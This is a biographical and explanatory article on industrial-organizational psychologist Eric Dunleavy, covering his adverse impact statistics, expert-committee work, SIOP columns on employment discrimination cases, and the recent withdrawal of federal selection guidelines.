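# Eric Dunleavy, industrial-organizational psychologist: career, publications and work on AI hiring tools

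## Education, early research and the move to DCI Consulting Group

Eric M. Dunleavy is an American industrial-organizational psychologist who specialises in testing whether employers' decisions about hiring, promotion and pay disadvantage particular groups. Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology is the study of people at work, including how employers test and choose them. Dunleavy is a vice president at DCI Consulting Group, which advises employers, and leads a group of I-O psychologists and labour economists there. According to DCI Consulting Group's *Eric Dunleavy, Ph.D*, his most recent work at the firm has been on bias audits of automated hiring tools, some of which use artificial intelligence.

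When US courts judge whether a hiring test is discriminatory, they need to know whether one group passes it at a much lower rate than another and whether scores are related to job performance. I-O psychologists take part in these cases because they are trained to research both questions.

### The law behind the work

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it illegal for US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The most obvious violation is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, such as a manager refusing to hire women. Adverse impact, which requires no intent, is a substantially lower rate of favourable employment decisions for one protected group than for another. Lawyers call a claim based on it disparate impact. A strength test that most men pass and most women fail has an adverse impact even if the employer would gladly hire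 more women, but adverse impact alone does not make the test unlawful.

The Supreme Court created the disparate impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power demanded a high school education and minimum scores on two aptitude tests from employees who wanted to work outside its lowest-paid department. The requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones, and the Court found that they were not a reasonable measure of job performance. Dunleavy's DCI colleague Joanna Colosimo (2010), in *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis*, traces how later law turned that ruling into a test with three steps:

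1. The people challenging a practice show, with statistics, that it disqualifies a protected group at a meaningfully higher rate.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even a job-related practice can be unlawful if the employer could have used a reasonable alternative with less impact. The Court introduced this idea in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

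An I-O psychologist can supply evidence at each step. The first involves comparing selection rates. The second involves validation, which is research showing that a selection procedure measures or predicts something the job requires. A selection procedure is any test, interview, screen or score that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The third step involves looking for another procedure that works about as well and leaves a smaller gap in selection rates.

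Two federal agencies did most of the enforcement. Title VII created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Labor Department, enforced Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. The order barred federal contractors from discriminating and required them to draw up affirmative action plans. OFCCP chose contractor sites for audit and examined their records of hiring, promotion and termination, so a company could face a discrimination case based on its hiring statistics even if no applicant had sued. Contractors therefore had good reason to pay someone to analyze their records before an audit.

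In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies published the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover both adverse impact and validation. Under their four-fifths (or 80%) rule, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.80 is a warning. In Colosimo's example, an employer hires 40 of 80 white applicants and 1 of 20 Asian applicants. The rates are 50% and 5%, so the impact ratio is 0.10.

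The federal government has begun to dismantle this system. Golden (2026) reported in *Labor Department issues rules axing affirmative action requirements for contractors* that the department issued final rules in August 2026 ending those requirements. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*; the description fits the Uniform Guidelines. No agency can repeal Title VII, which is a statute. But Dunleavy built most of his career under the older rules, and his early work at DCI is hard to understand without knowing them.

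### Houston and the American Institutes for Research

Dunleavy earned an honors B.A. in psychology from Saint Anselm College in 2000. He then earned an M.A. (2002) and a Ph.D. (2004) in I-O psychology at the University of Houston, with a concentration in data analysis, according to the EEOC's *Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD* (2016), a biography from a public meeting at which he testified.

His last job before DCI was as a senior research scientist in the Workforce Research and Analysis Program at the American Institutes for Research (AIR). DCI's president, David Cohen, described Dunleavy's two main kinds of work there in *DCI Consulting Group Names Eric Dunleavy, Ph.D. As Senior Human Resources Consultant*. Dunleavy did expert-witness analysis for AIR's Equity Analysis litigation group, examining employment actions for possible discrimination. Such analysis provides the calculations behind an expert's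 opinion and does not necessarily involve testifying. He also built and analysed large organisational databases for the Defense Department.

He was also the last-named of six AIR authors on *Literacy in Everyday Life* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2007), a report on adult literacy that the US Department of Education published in April 2007. It reported on a 2003 assessment of more than 19,000 people aged 16 and over, living in households or prisons. The assessors gave people tasks, rather than asking them how well they could read, and scored the results on three scales from 0 to 500. Prose literacy covered continuous texts such as news stories, document literacy covered materials such as job applications and payroll forms, and quantitative literacy covered sums that come up in print, such as working out a tip.

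Average prose and document literacy had not changed significantly since 1992, while quantitative literacy had risen. Between 30 and 35 percent of adults in the lowest of four literacy levels worked in service jobs, compared with 7 to 10 percent of those in the highest. Kutner and colleagues warned readers not to infer causes from such figures, because many of the background factors were related to one another.

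Literacy research and employment law use similar statistics. Kutner and colleagues compared group averages and called a difference statistically significant only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. OFCCP and many courts apply roughly the same threshold to gaps in hiring rates, usually expressed as two standard deviations. The cover lists six names, and the report does not show which analyses were Dunleavy's.

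### Posts at DCI

Dunleavy joined DCI in 2007 as a senior human resources consultant in its Washington office. Cohen listed his areas of work as pay equity analysis, employee selection and test validation, and support for clients in OFCCP audits and litigation. Dunleavy was also co-writing a legal column for his profession's newsletter at the time.

By March 2012 Dunleavy was a principal consultant at DCI, the title he used to sign several posts that year on *Welcome to the DCI Consulting Blog*. An older biography on his Society for Human Resource Management speaker page, *Eric Dunleavy, Ph.D*, describes the job as audit and litigation consulting, with a recent focus on advanced adverse impact statistics and validation research for OFCCP cases. By October 2016 he was director of DCI's Personnel Selection and Litigation Support Services Group. DCI now lists him as vice president of Employment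 and Litigation Services.

Dunleavy's job titles changed more than the type of work he did. DCI sells its services to employers and to management law firms, according to SHRM's *David Cohen*, a profile of the firm's founder. An employer that wants a new hiring test needs a work analysis, which is a study of what the job involves, and then validation evidence that the test measures something the job requires. Once the test is in use, somebody has to compare pass rates between groups. If an agency or a group of applicants brings a claim, the employer's lawyers need a specialist who can check the other side's statistics and defend or criticise the validation study.

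In September 2014, Dunleavy wrote about a settlement by a General Electric subsidiary in Ohio. The company had agreed to pay $537,000 after OFCCP alleged that a set of its employment tests had an adverse impact on women.

From the start Dunleavy was also on the staff of the Center for Corporate Equality, a nonprofit association of employers in Washington. Its members were senior managers responsible for compliance, pay and staffing at large corporations. The Center was closely connected to DCI, whose president, Cohen, was also the Center's senior vice president.

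### The review of OFCCP settlements

The Center published Cohen and Dunleavy's best-documented early project on March 11, 2009. OFCCP had been announcing record results for several years. For fiscal years 2005 through 2008 it reported nearly 16,000 audits and about $215.8 million for some 76,800 workers, but it disclosed very little about what the contractors had done wrong. The Center therefore obtained all the fiscal year 2007 settlements from OFCCP's six regional offices and analysed those in which a contractor paid money over alleged systemic discrimination, which affects a large group of people. Of these 61 settlements, 58 were conciliation agreements, which the agency negotiates with the contractor, and three were consent decrees. The Department of Labor (2007) had put that year's total at $51,680,950 for 22,251 workers, or about $2,300 per worker.

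Cohen and Dunleavy summarised the results in the July 2009 issue of *The Industrial-Organizational Psychologist*, the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's main US professional body. Almost 95 percent of the settlements concerned hiring and the rest concerned pay. None focused on promotion or termination. About three-quarters involved lower-level jobs such as labourer and machine operative. Women and minorities were the protected group in about equal numbers of settlements, and in three it was non-Hispanics, including white people. Audits took an average of two and a half years to reach agreement.

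Employers also learned that OFCCP relied on tests of statistical significance, which are used to judge whether chance alone could plausibly explain a gap. None of the settlements mentioned the four-fifths rule.

The choice of test matters a great deal for large employers. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and a company hires 50 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.96, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but the gap is about 2.8 standard deviations, above the threshold of two that OFCCP used. A company that checked only the four-fifths rule would have thought it was safe. Cohen and Dunleavy discussed the practical implications in a March 2009 article for a Washington association of testing specialists. According to DCI Consulting Group's summary, they argued that contractors needed to understand the agency's statistics to run the same analyses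 themselves and be ready for an audit.

Twelve of the settlements described the challenged hiring practices. Six involved screening tools such as résumé reviews and scored application forms, four involved paper-and-pencil tests and two involved interviews, with some overlap. Subjective decisions came up repeatedly. Some employers had used a procedure developed for one job to hire for another. Others had hired a few people who failed the test, which made it hard to argue that passing was necessary. When a practice had adverse impact and the employer had no validation study, OFCCP treated the practice as discriminatory. OFCCP was applying the second step of the *Griggs* test, which helps explain why contractors paid for validation research.

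The review's counts cover every settlement OFCCP supplied that met a clear criterion, which makes them a good basis for describing a single year. They are poor evidence of how common discrimination was, because companies settled these allegations without a finding at trial. Cohen and Dunleavy cautioned against using the results to predict enforcement, and they expected substantially more pay cases in later years. Many of the audits had begun in 2003 and 2004, before OFCCP changed how it picked sites and before it issued its 2006 standards on pay discrimination.

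The review also argued for more transparency, although Cohen insisted that it "contains no judgments". Its subtitle was "A Call for Transparency in OFCCP Reporting", and the newsletter article ended by complaining that the public was being denied information it needed. Dunleavy was milder in the press release for the review, DCI Consulting Group's *The Center for Corporate Equality Calls for Transparency in OFCCP Reporting*. He commented that the data "confirms what OFCCP has been telling us all along", namely that systemic discrimination was a priority on which the agency had spent considerable resources. The Center repeated the review for fiscal year 2008, when the total had risen to $67,518,982 for 24,508 workers, according to DCI Consulting Group's *Center For Corporate Equality Releases OFCCP FY2008 Report*.

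### Teaching and expert work

Dunleavy has also taught graduate students as an adjunct. The EEOC biography lists courses in multivariate statistics and applied measurement at George Mason University, and one on legal issues in selection at the Shady Grove campus of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. He is also on the faculty of the Institute for Workplace Equality, a nonprofit employer association that Cohen co-founded to educate federal contractors about their obligations.

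He has served as an expert in legal disputes over hiring, promotion, performance measurement and pay. DCI Consulting Group describes him as a "consulting or testifying expert". A testifying expert gives an opinion that the other side can question, while a consulting expert advises the lawyers and usually stays out of public view. DCI does not name the cases but says they involved Title VII, Executive Order 11246, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over, and the California Fair Pay Act, which bars employers from paying people differently because of their sex.

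## How he measures adverse impact: the 2010 expert report and the 2017 book

Employers rarely hire two groups at exactly the same rate, so an analyst needs a way to decide when a gap counts as evidence of adverse impact. Much of Dunleavy's published work is about this problem. He argues that analysts should ask both whether chance could plausibly explain the gap and whether it is big enough to matter.

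### The impact ratio and the Z test

A group's selection rate is the number of people the employer selects from it divided by the number who applied. If $p_1$ is the higher of two groups' selection rates and $p_2$ is the lower, then

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

This ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.80, measures practical significance, because it describes the size of the gap. The usual test of statistical significance is the two-proportion Z test:

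$$Z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard deviation, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if group membership made no difference. A Z of 2 is the two-standard-deviation threshold that OFCCP and many courts have used.

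The employer in the earlier example hires 50 percent of 10,000 men and 48 percent of 10,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.96. With so many applicants, the standard deviation of the difference in hiring rates is only 0.7 of a percentage point, so the two-point gap gives a Z of about 2.8.

Now suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to a small employer, which hires ten of the men (50 percent) and six of the women (30 percent). The impact ratio is 0.60, which clearly violates the four-fifths rule. But the standard deviation is now 15 percentage points, and Z is only about 1.3. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.78.

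With samples this small, many analysts prefer Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it. For the small employer, that probability is about one in three. Colosimo notes that some statisticians would use Fisher's test for samples of any size, while others think it classifies too few gaps as significant.

The ratio and the Z test disagree because only the Z test takes account of the number of applicants. If the selection rates stay the same, Z grows with the square root of the size of the pool. Dunleavy and two co-authors showed this at a 2010 conference with a table that he later reprinted in SIOP's newsletter. Their imaginary employer always hires 99 percent of men and 98 percent of women:

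| Applicants of each sex | Impact ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.84 |
| 1,200 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 5.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 58.17 |

This is a good argument against relying on the Z test alone, but it is less convincing as proof that the gap is trivial. The same employer rejects 1 percent of men and 2 percent of women, so women are twice as likely to be turned away. The odds ratio, which divides the men's odds of being hired by the women's, is about 2. Judging the size of a gap still requires choosing a measure, and the choice can change the answer.

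Under the Uniform Guidelines, as reproduced by the Department of Labor, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A gap that violates the rule may not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. This wording gives the small employer a good defence, and the large one can at least argue that two percentage points do not matter in practice. Requiring both kinds of significance usually produces fewer findings of adverse impact than requiring one, and never more. Employers, whom Dunleavy's firm advises, therefore have a stake in the debate.

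Independent research supports combining the measures. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found that the rule raises false alarms and that adding a significance test removes many of them. The added test mostly helps small employers. Dunleavy has put more emphasis on large employers, where even small gaps can be statistically significant.

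### What 70 experts agreed on

In 2010 the Center for Corporate Equality, the employers' association where Dunleavy was on the staff, set out to learn whether specialists agreed on how to do adverse impact analyses. Cohen, Aamodt and Dunleavy reported the results in *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses* (2010). The committee had 70 members, including I-O psychologists, labour economists, human resources practitioners, lawyers for both plaintiffs and employers, and former OFCCP and EEOC officials. Dunleavy helped organise the committee and was a member, but it made its recommendations collectively.

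The members received a long questionnaire about how they would handle common problems, and 64 of them answered. Forty-five then met for two days at Georgetown University, where separate groups on data, statistics and law discussed the topics on which the answers had differed. A subcommittee reviewed the draft before the Center released it for free on September 15, 2010. Current agency officials had declined to join because of conflicts of interest, but the Center briefed OFCCP, the EEOC and the Justice Department a week before publication.

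The committee included plaintiffs' lawyers and former enforcement officials, which makes its points of agreement more credible than if it had consisted only of employers' advisers. But an employers' association convened the committee, and a majority view among its members does not settle a legal question.

One basic question was whom to count as an applicant, since that number is the denominator of every selection rate. Cohen and Dunleavy described the committee's answer in an interview, HR Daily Advisor's *CCE Offers Report on Adverse Impact Analyses*. A job seeker counts if they:

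- express interest in an open position
- follow the employer's rules for applying
- meet the basic qualifications
- actually receive consideration from the employer
- do not withdraw

The committee also agreed that, in most situations, a person who applies several times should count once. Dunleavy, Mueller and three colleagues had already used simulation to study how such people affect the results, in *On the Consequences of Frequent Applicants in Adverse Impact Analyses* (2008). Online applications had made the issue more pressing, because applying for ten jobs took little more effort than applying for one.

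A few people who apply repeatedly can greatly distort an adverse impact analysis. Suppose an employer hires 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, so the impact ratio is 1. Fifty of the rejected women applied ten times each, and everyone else applied once. An analyst who counts applications instead of people will find 1,450 applications from women, a selection rate of 13.8 percent for women and an impact ratio of 0.69. Z is about 4.1, but this is also misleading because the Z test assumes that applications are independent, and ten rejections of the same person usually are not.

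Applicants who did not state their race or sex were a harder problem. The committee advised employers not to guess these details from the rest of the application. Its members disagreed on whether employers should fill them in after meeting the candidate.

The committee recommended using several statistical measures, provided each adds information, and pairing a test of statistical significance with a measure of practical significance. It did not endorse any particular test or measure. Many members called the four-fifths rule arbitrary and uninformative, while others used it and pointed out that the Uniform Guidelines essentially require it. The committee viewed "flip-flop" rules, in which an analyst checks whether changing a few hiring decisions would reverse the conclusion, slightly more favorably, but mainly for small samples.

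Cohen and Dunleavy told HR Daily Advisor they were surprised the committee agreed that both statistical and practical significance should be considered, since many specialists had recently relied mainly on significance tests. But the agreement was fairly limited, because an employer with an impact ratio of 0.96 and a Z of 2.8 would learn from the report to look at both numbers, but not what to conclude from them.

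### How pooling changes the answer

An employer with many job openings also has to decide whether to analyse them together. The committee's general aim was that an analysis should mirror the way the employer really makes decisions, and pooling unlike jobs can badly distort the picture. In this invented example, Employer A treats men and women identically in each job, while Employer B hires women at a lower rate in both:

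| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A, warehouse | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer A, office | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.00 |
| **Employer A, pooled** | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | **0.43** |
| Employer B, warehouse | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Employer B, office | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.67 |
| **Employer B, pooled** | 36 of 100 (36%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | **1.00** |

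Pooling creates a gap at Employer A because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. At Employer B, most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get, so pooling hides the gap.

Analysing every job separately also has a drawback, because small samples rarely produce significant results. If ten departments each hired 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the Z for each department would be well below 2, but the Z for all ten combined would be about 4.1.

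A compromise is to compare men and women within each job and then combine the results. The Mantel-Haenszel test estimates how many women the employer would have hired in each job if sex made no difference, then adds up the shortfalls. At Employer B the shortfall is 1.6 women in the warehouse and 3.2 in the office, which totals 4.8, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Colosimo mentions this test and the Breslow-Day test, which checks whether the gap is similar enough across jobs for a combined figure to make sense.

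### *Stagi v. Amtrak*

A federal appeals court considered both pooling and practical significance in *Stagi v. Amtrak* (2010). Dunleavy and Art Gutman, a Florida Tech psychologist who had also been on the committee, wrote about the case in the April 2011 issue of SIOP's newsletter.

Amtrak, the US passenger railway, required union employees to spend a year in their current position before moving into management. Two women lost management jobs when Amtrak eliminated their positions, and they had to take lower jobs based on seniority. The one-year rule then stopped them from applying to return to management. They sued on behalf of a class of women, arguing that the rule had an adverse impact on women Amtrak had laid off.

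The women's expert combined the data from 716 "feeder pools", the groups of employees from which Amtrak could promote, and found a statistically significant gap. Amtrak's expert analysed each pool separately, combined the weighted results and found no adverse impact. Even in the first expert's combined data, the impact ratio was 0.97 and the shortfall was six women in more than 600 decisions. In 2009 the trial court ruled for Amtrak without a trial, holding that the evidence lacked both statistical and practical significance.

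The Third Circuit reversed that decision in August 2010. It called the case close, but held that pooling was "not obviously incorrect" and sent the dispute back to the trial court. It also held that a statistically significant result could support an inference of causation without proof of practical significance. It did not find the four-fifths rule persuasive.

Dunleavy and Gutman thought this came close to treating statistical significance as if it were practical significance. Their main objection was that, since the Uniform Guidelines were issued in 1978, online recruiting had produced applicant pools so large that almost any difference in rates would be statistically significant. They also warned that people misread the test. A gap of four standard deviations makes chance a less likely explanation than a gap of two does, but it is not twice as large and does not mean twice as much discrimination.

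Dunleavy and Gutman compared this with test validation. If an employer defended a test by showing that its scores had a correlation of 0.03 with job performance, the result could be statistically significant with several thousand test takers. Few psychologists would be impressed, because the test would predict almost nothing. Dunleavy and Gutman asked why a one-point gap in selection rates should be treated as more meaningful. They suggested requiring a significance test to rule out chance, and then a judgment that the gap was large enough to support an inference of discrimination. Some older court rulings had combined the two kinds of evidence, but they acknowledged that recent ones had not.

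Dunleavy and Gutman also gave an argument against their own position. Statistical evidence of disparate impact only requires the employer to show that its procedure is related to the job, the second step of the *Griggs* test, and does not prove discrimination. They wrote that the law's purpose was perhaps to make all large employers validate their selection procedures, because those procedures affect so many people. If so, a statistical test that flags nearly every large employer is working as intended, but they thought employers should be told that this was the rule.

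That argument is stronger than the column's brief treatment suggests. A gap of two percentage points can be small as a ratio and still affect many people. In the example with 10,000 applicants of each sex, hiring women at the men's rate would have given women 200 more jobs. The argument is weaker in cases about intentional discrimination, where, as Dunleavy and Gutman pointed out, a significant gap may influence the final ruling as well as shift the burden to the employer.

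In *Disparate Statistics*, Tobia describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether small impacts are legally insignificant.

### The 2017 book

Dunleavy returned to these questions in *Adverse Impact Analysis* (2017), a book he edited with Scott Morris, a professor of I-O psychology at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Morris and Dunleavy describe it as the first edited volume devoted solely to measuring adverse impact and analysing equal employment data. The contributors include psychologists, statisticians, labour economists, lawyers and federal compliance officers. The book covers hiring, promotion, pay and termination.

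In the opening chapter, the editors define adverse impact as a statistical result and disparate impact as the legal framework for deciding whether that result violates the law, though people often use the terms interchangeably. They also say that common selection tools tend to produce different average scores for different racial, ethnic, sex and age groups, so gaps are probably normal even without discrimination. They think this makes it more important to explain the gaps, and they cite professional standards that require research into the causes.

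Cyrus Mehri and Michael Lieder wrote a chapter of the book from the perspective of plaintiffs' lawyers, and David Ross and Gina Merrill wrote one from the defence side. Dunleavy told Ruland that reading the two back to back was "a fascinating exercise" (*Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*). He and Morris contributed a chapter on pooling data, which grew out of their work for a SIOP task force. Dunleavy also told Ruland that most of the issues in the book apply to selection tools that use AI, although AI may raise others.

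"Measuring practical significance in adverse impact analysis", which Dunleavy wrote with Fred Oswald and Amy Shaw, is the chapter with the clearest influence on government. OFCCP cited it in guidance for federal contractors, as his DCI colleague Sarah Layman reported in *OFCCP Releases FAQ Guidance on Practical Significance and Validation of Selection Procedures*. In the guidance, OFCCP defined practical significance as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group". It also accepted that a barely noticeable gap may be statistically significant in a large data set.

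This was a real change for OFCCP, which had relied on significance tests in its 2007 settlements and never mentioned the four-fifths rule in them. By 2020 it was using practical significance to judge the strength of its findings and to decide which cases to put resources into. Its measures included the shortfall, the impact ratio and the odds ratio. It did not adopt a single standard and acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the law firm Littler, that no measure of practical significance is universally accepted. The citation shows that OFCCP's staff considered the chapter useful, but not that it changed their minds. The Center for Corporate Equality had briefed the agency on the committee's similar recommendations years earlier.

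Most of that guidance is now of historical interest, because the government has withdrawn the affirmative action rules for contractors and, as the law firm Ogletree reported in July 2026, proposed to stop funding OFCCP. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from the federal government's own hiring rules. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of the Guidelines and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Local law still uses impact ratios, including in New York City's rules on auditing automated hiring tools.

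## Work for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology

I-O psychologists design hiring tests that employers may have to defend in court, but few have legal training. Dunleavy helped explain employment law to them. According to Ruland, he co-wrote "On the Legal Front", a column in SIOP's quarterly newsletter, for seven years. His co-author, Art Gutman, also joined him in criticising the *Stagi* ruling.

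Dunleavy won SIOP's first early-career award for contributions to practice in 2011 and became a Fellow in 2015. SIOP said he had taken "a leadership role in educating his professional colleagues" about employment law. It credited him with co-authoring more than 30 articles in the newsletter, six in its journal and 13 in the quarterly of the Personnel Testing Council of Metropolitan Washington, and with more than 40 sessions at professional meetings. It also cited his applied research at AIR and DCI.

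### The columns on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

Gutman and Dunleavy wrote about *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* before and after the Supreme Court decided it in 2011. Six women had sued Wal-Mart in 2001, alleging that it paid women less than men in comparable jobs and gave them fewer and later promotions. They wanted to represent all the women who worked at its 3,400 stores, a group of between 500,000 and 1.5 million. A court has to certify a class before a few people can sue on behalf of many, and the two sides were still disputing certification ten years later.

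Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the members of a class to share a common claim, a requirement known as commonality. They can use Rule 23(b)(2) if they mainly want a court order that changes the employer's conduct, but if they mainly want money, they have to use Rule 23(b)(3), which is harder to satisfy. The women suing Wal-Mart chose Rule 23(b)(2), although they also wanted back pay. This choice would have let them use statistics to work out who was owed money, and Wal-Mart objected that it would never get to defend its individual decisions.

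In the July 2011 issue of SIOP's newsletter, written before the Supreme Court ruled, Gutman and Dunleavy used the oral arguments to predict that Wal-Mart would win, calling the class "too big to succeed". Justice Kennedy, often the deciding vote, could not see what the unlawful policy was, because the women's lawyer blamed both a strong central culture and managers' unchecked discretion. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor were more sympathetic to the women but still doubted that Rule 23(b)(2) applied. Gutman and Dunleavy therefore thought the Court would probably avoid its usual 5–4 split in discrimination cases.

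Wal-Mart won on June 20, 2011, as Gutman and Dunleavy had predicted, though they were only half right about the vote. All nine justices agreed that the women had used the wrong rule, but the Court split 5–4 on whether they had a common claim. Justice Scalia wrote for the five who said they did not, which ended the class action. The other four would have let a lower court consider certifying the class under Rule 23(b)(3).

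In the October issue of SIOP's newsletter, they also revised their view of why the class failed. They wrote that the women were challenging millions of decisions by different managers, and nothing tied those decisions together. The majority had not necessarily set a maximum class size, so large classes could still succeed. They gave the example of *Velez v. Novartis* (2010), in which a judge approved up to $152.5 million for 6,026 saleswomen.

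The ruling also affected the kind of evidence that I-O psychologists and other social scientists give in court. William Bielby, a sociologist, had testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it "vulnerable" to gender bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5 percent or 95 percent of its decisions. Scalia disregarded his testimony, in effect treating it as junk science, according to Gutman and Dunleavy. The women's other experts had found statistically significant gaps between men and women. The majority replied that showing an overall gap under a policy of managerial discretion does not identify a "specific employment practice". Gutman and Dunleavy concluded that a class probably needs to identify a practice that affects all its members similarly.

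This conclusion complicates the advice in their July column, where they wrote that structured, job-related procedures were the most defensible way to make employment decisions and that a Wal-Mart victory would not shield employers who relied on unstructured ones. Scalia gave a biased company-wide test as an example of what would clearly justify a class action, so an employer that gives everyone the same test is easier to sue in a class action than one that lets thousands of managers use their own judgment. The July advice holds up better once a case gets past certification, because the employer can defend a test by validating it, which is hardly possible for the individual judgments of thousands of managers.

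Gutman and Dunleavy ended the October column by warning that employers had more to fear from government agencies, and from small cases that grew, than from another case on the scale of *Dukes*. Soon after the *Dukes* ruling, EEOC commissioners had suggested that it would not directly affect their agency's enforcement, and Labor Secretary Hilda Solis had said that Rule 23 did not apply to OFCCP.

### The 2011 request to review the Uniform Guidelines

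In January 2011, President Obama ordered federal agencies to plan a review of their existing regulations. SIOP asked the EEOC, the Labor Department and the Justice Department to include the Uniform Guidelines in their reviews. Dunleavy and Doug Reynolds, of the consulting firm Development Dimensions International, explained the request in the July newsletter and reprinted most of the letter to the EEOC. SIOP's president, Eduardo Salas, had signed the letter after the society's Executive Board reviewed a draft.

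When a selection procedure has adverse impact, the Guidelines let an employer validate it with any of three kinds of study:

- **Criterion-related:** the employer checks whether people with higher scores do the job better.
- **Content:** the employer shows that the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists.
- **Construct:** the employer shows that the test measures a trait the job requires.

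The employer must also look for alternatives, as in the third step of the *Griggs* test.

SIOP objected that the technical advice in the Guidelines was 33 years old. Since 1978, psychologists had refined the theory of validation and developed new ways to show that a test was valid, and employers had begun using new testing technology. SIOP had revised its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* three times. The differences between the Guidelines and later research left employers, agencies and courts unsure how to judge whether a test was job-related. The Guidelines were meant to match professional standards, but the standards they cited dated from 1974.

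SIOP's letter gave no specific examples of these differences. James Sharf, a psychologist who had helped negotiate the Guidelines, described one in the same issue of the newsletter. In the early 1970s, psychologists commonly believed that a test could be valid in one workplace and not in another, and that each employer therefore needed its own study. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that small samples made results look more varied than they were.

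If a test correlates 0.30 with job performance everywhere and many employers each study 50 workers, the standard error is about 0.13, so most of the results will fall between 0.04 and 0.56 by chance alone. Some employers will conclude that the test is useless and others that it is excellent. Combining the studies removes most of this noise. According to Sharf, Schmidt presented the findings to the negotiators, but they kept the older view.

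SIOP asked the agencies to make the Guidelines one of the first regulations they reviewed, and offered to assemble a group of experts to help. Reynolds and Dunleavy cautioned that the agencies did not have to revise anything and that a revision would take a lot of work. They noted that the Society for Human Resource Management and the Center for Corporate Equality had made similar requests. Dunleavy was on the Center's staff, so its request was not entirely independent.

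The psychologists Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks went further in *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011), arguing that the government should rescind or rewrite the guidelines. They criticised the guidelines' emphasis on local studies and division of validity into separate types. They also objected to treating a gap in pass rates between groups as a sign of a bad test, because groups can differ on average in the job-related skills a good test measures.

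Several psychologists replied in the same journal. Alan Mead and Scott Morris, who later edited the adverse impact book with Dunleavy, wanted to keep the Guidelines' core principles. Gerald Barrett and two colleagues called their reply *Better the Devil You Know*. The Guidelines' critics had the stronger scientific case, since little of the research SIOP cited existed in 1978. But rescinding the Guidelines would not have repealed disparate impact law, so employers would still have had to show that their tests were job-related, with less guidance on how to do it.

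### The EEOC task force and the 2018 Principles

The agencies did not revise the Guidelines. SIOP also formed a task force, chaired by Dunleavy, to develop a dialogue with the EEOC. He and Morris wrote a white paper for the task force on when to pool data in adverse impact analysis, the question that had divided the experts in *Stagi*. The paper went to the EEOC's leadership in 2016 but had no legal force.

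SIOP had more control over its own *Principles*. Dunleavy sat on the committee that wrote the fifth edition, published in 2018. An employer that follows the *Principles* normally begins by studying the work, decides what the scores are supposed to predict, and collects evidence that they do. It also checks for predictive bias, such as when a test predicts worse performance for one group than its members go on to achieve. It then documents the research so that others can judge it.

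| | Uniform Guidelines (1978) | SIOP Principles (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Federal guidelines that courts often consult | Voluntary professional guidance |
| When to validate | When a procedure has adverse impact | Whenever an employer relies on a procedure |
| View of validity | Three types of study | One concept, with several sources of evidence |
| Research from other workplaces | Accepted under narrow conditions | Accepted more widely, including combined results from many studies |

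The difference in when to validate a test matters most in practice. If all groups pass a test at similar rates, the Guidelines allow an employer to use it even if it predicts nothing. This would be bad practice under the Principles, but no agency enforces them.

### The Guidelines in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact. SIOP responded to the executive order in December 2025 with a policy brief, *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which lists no individual author.

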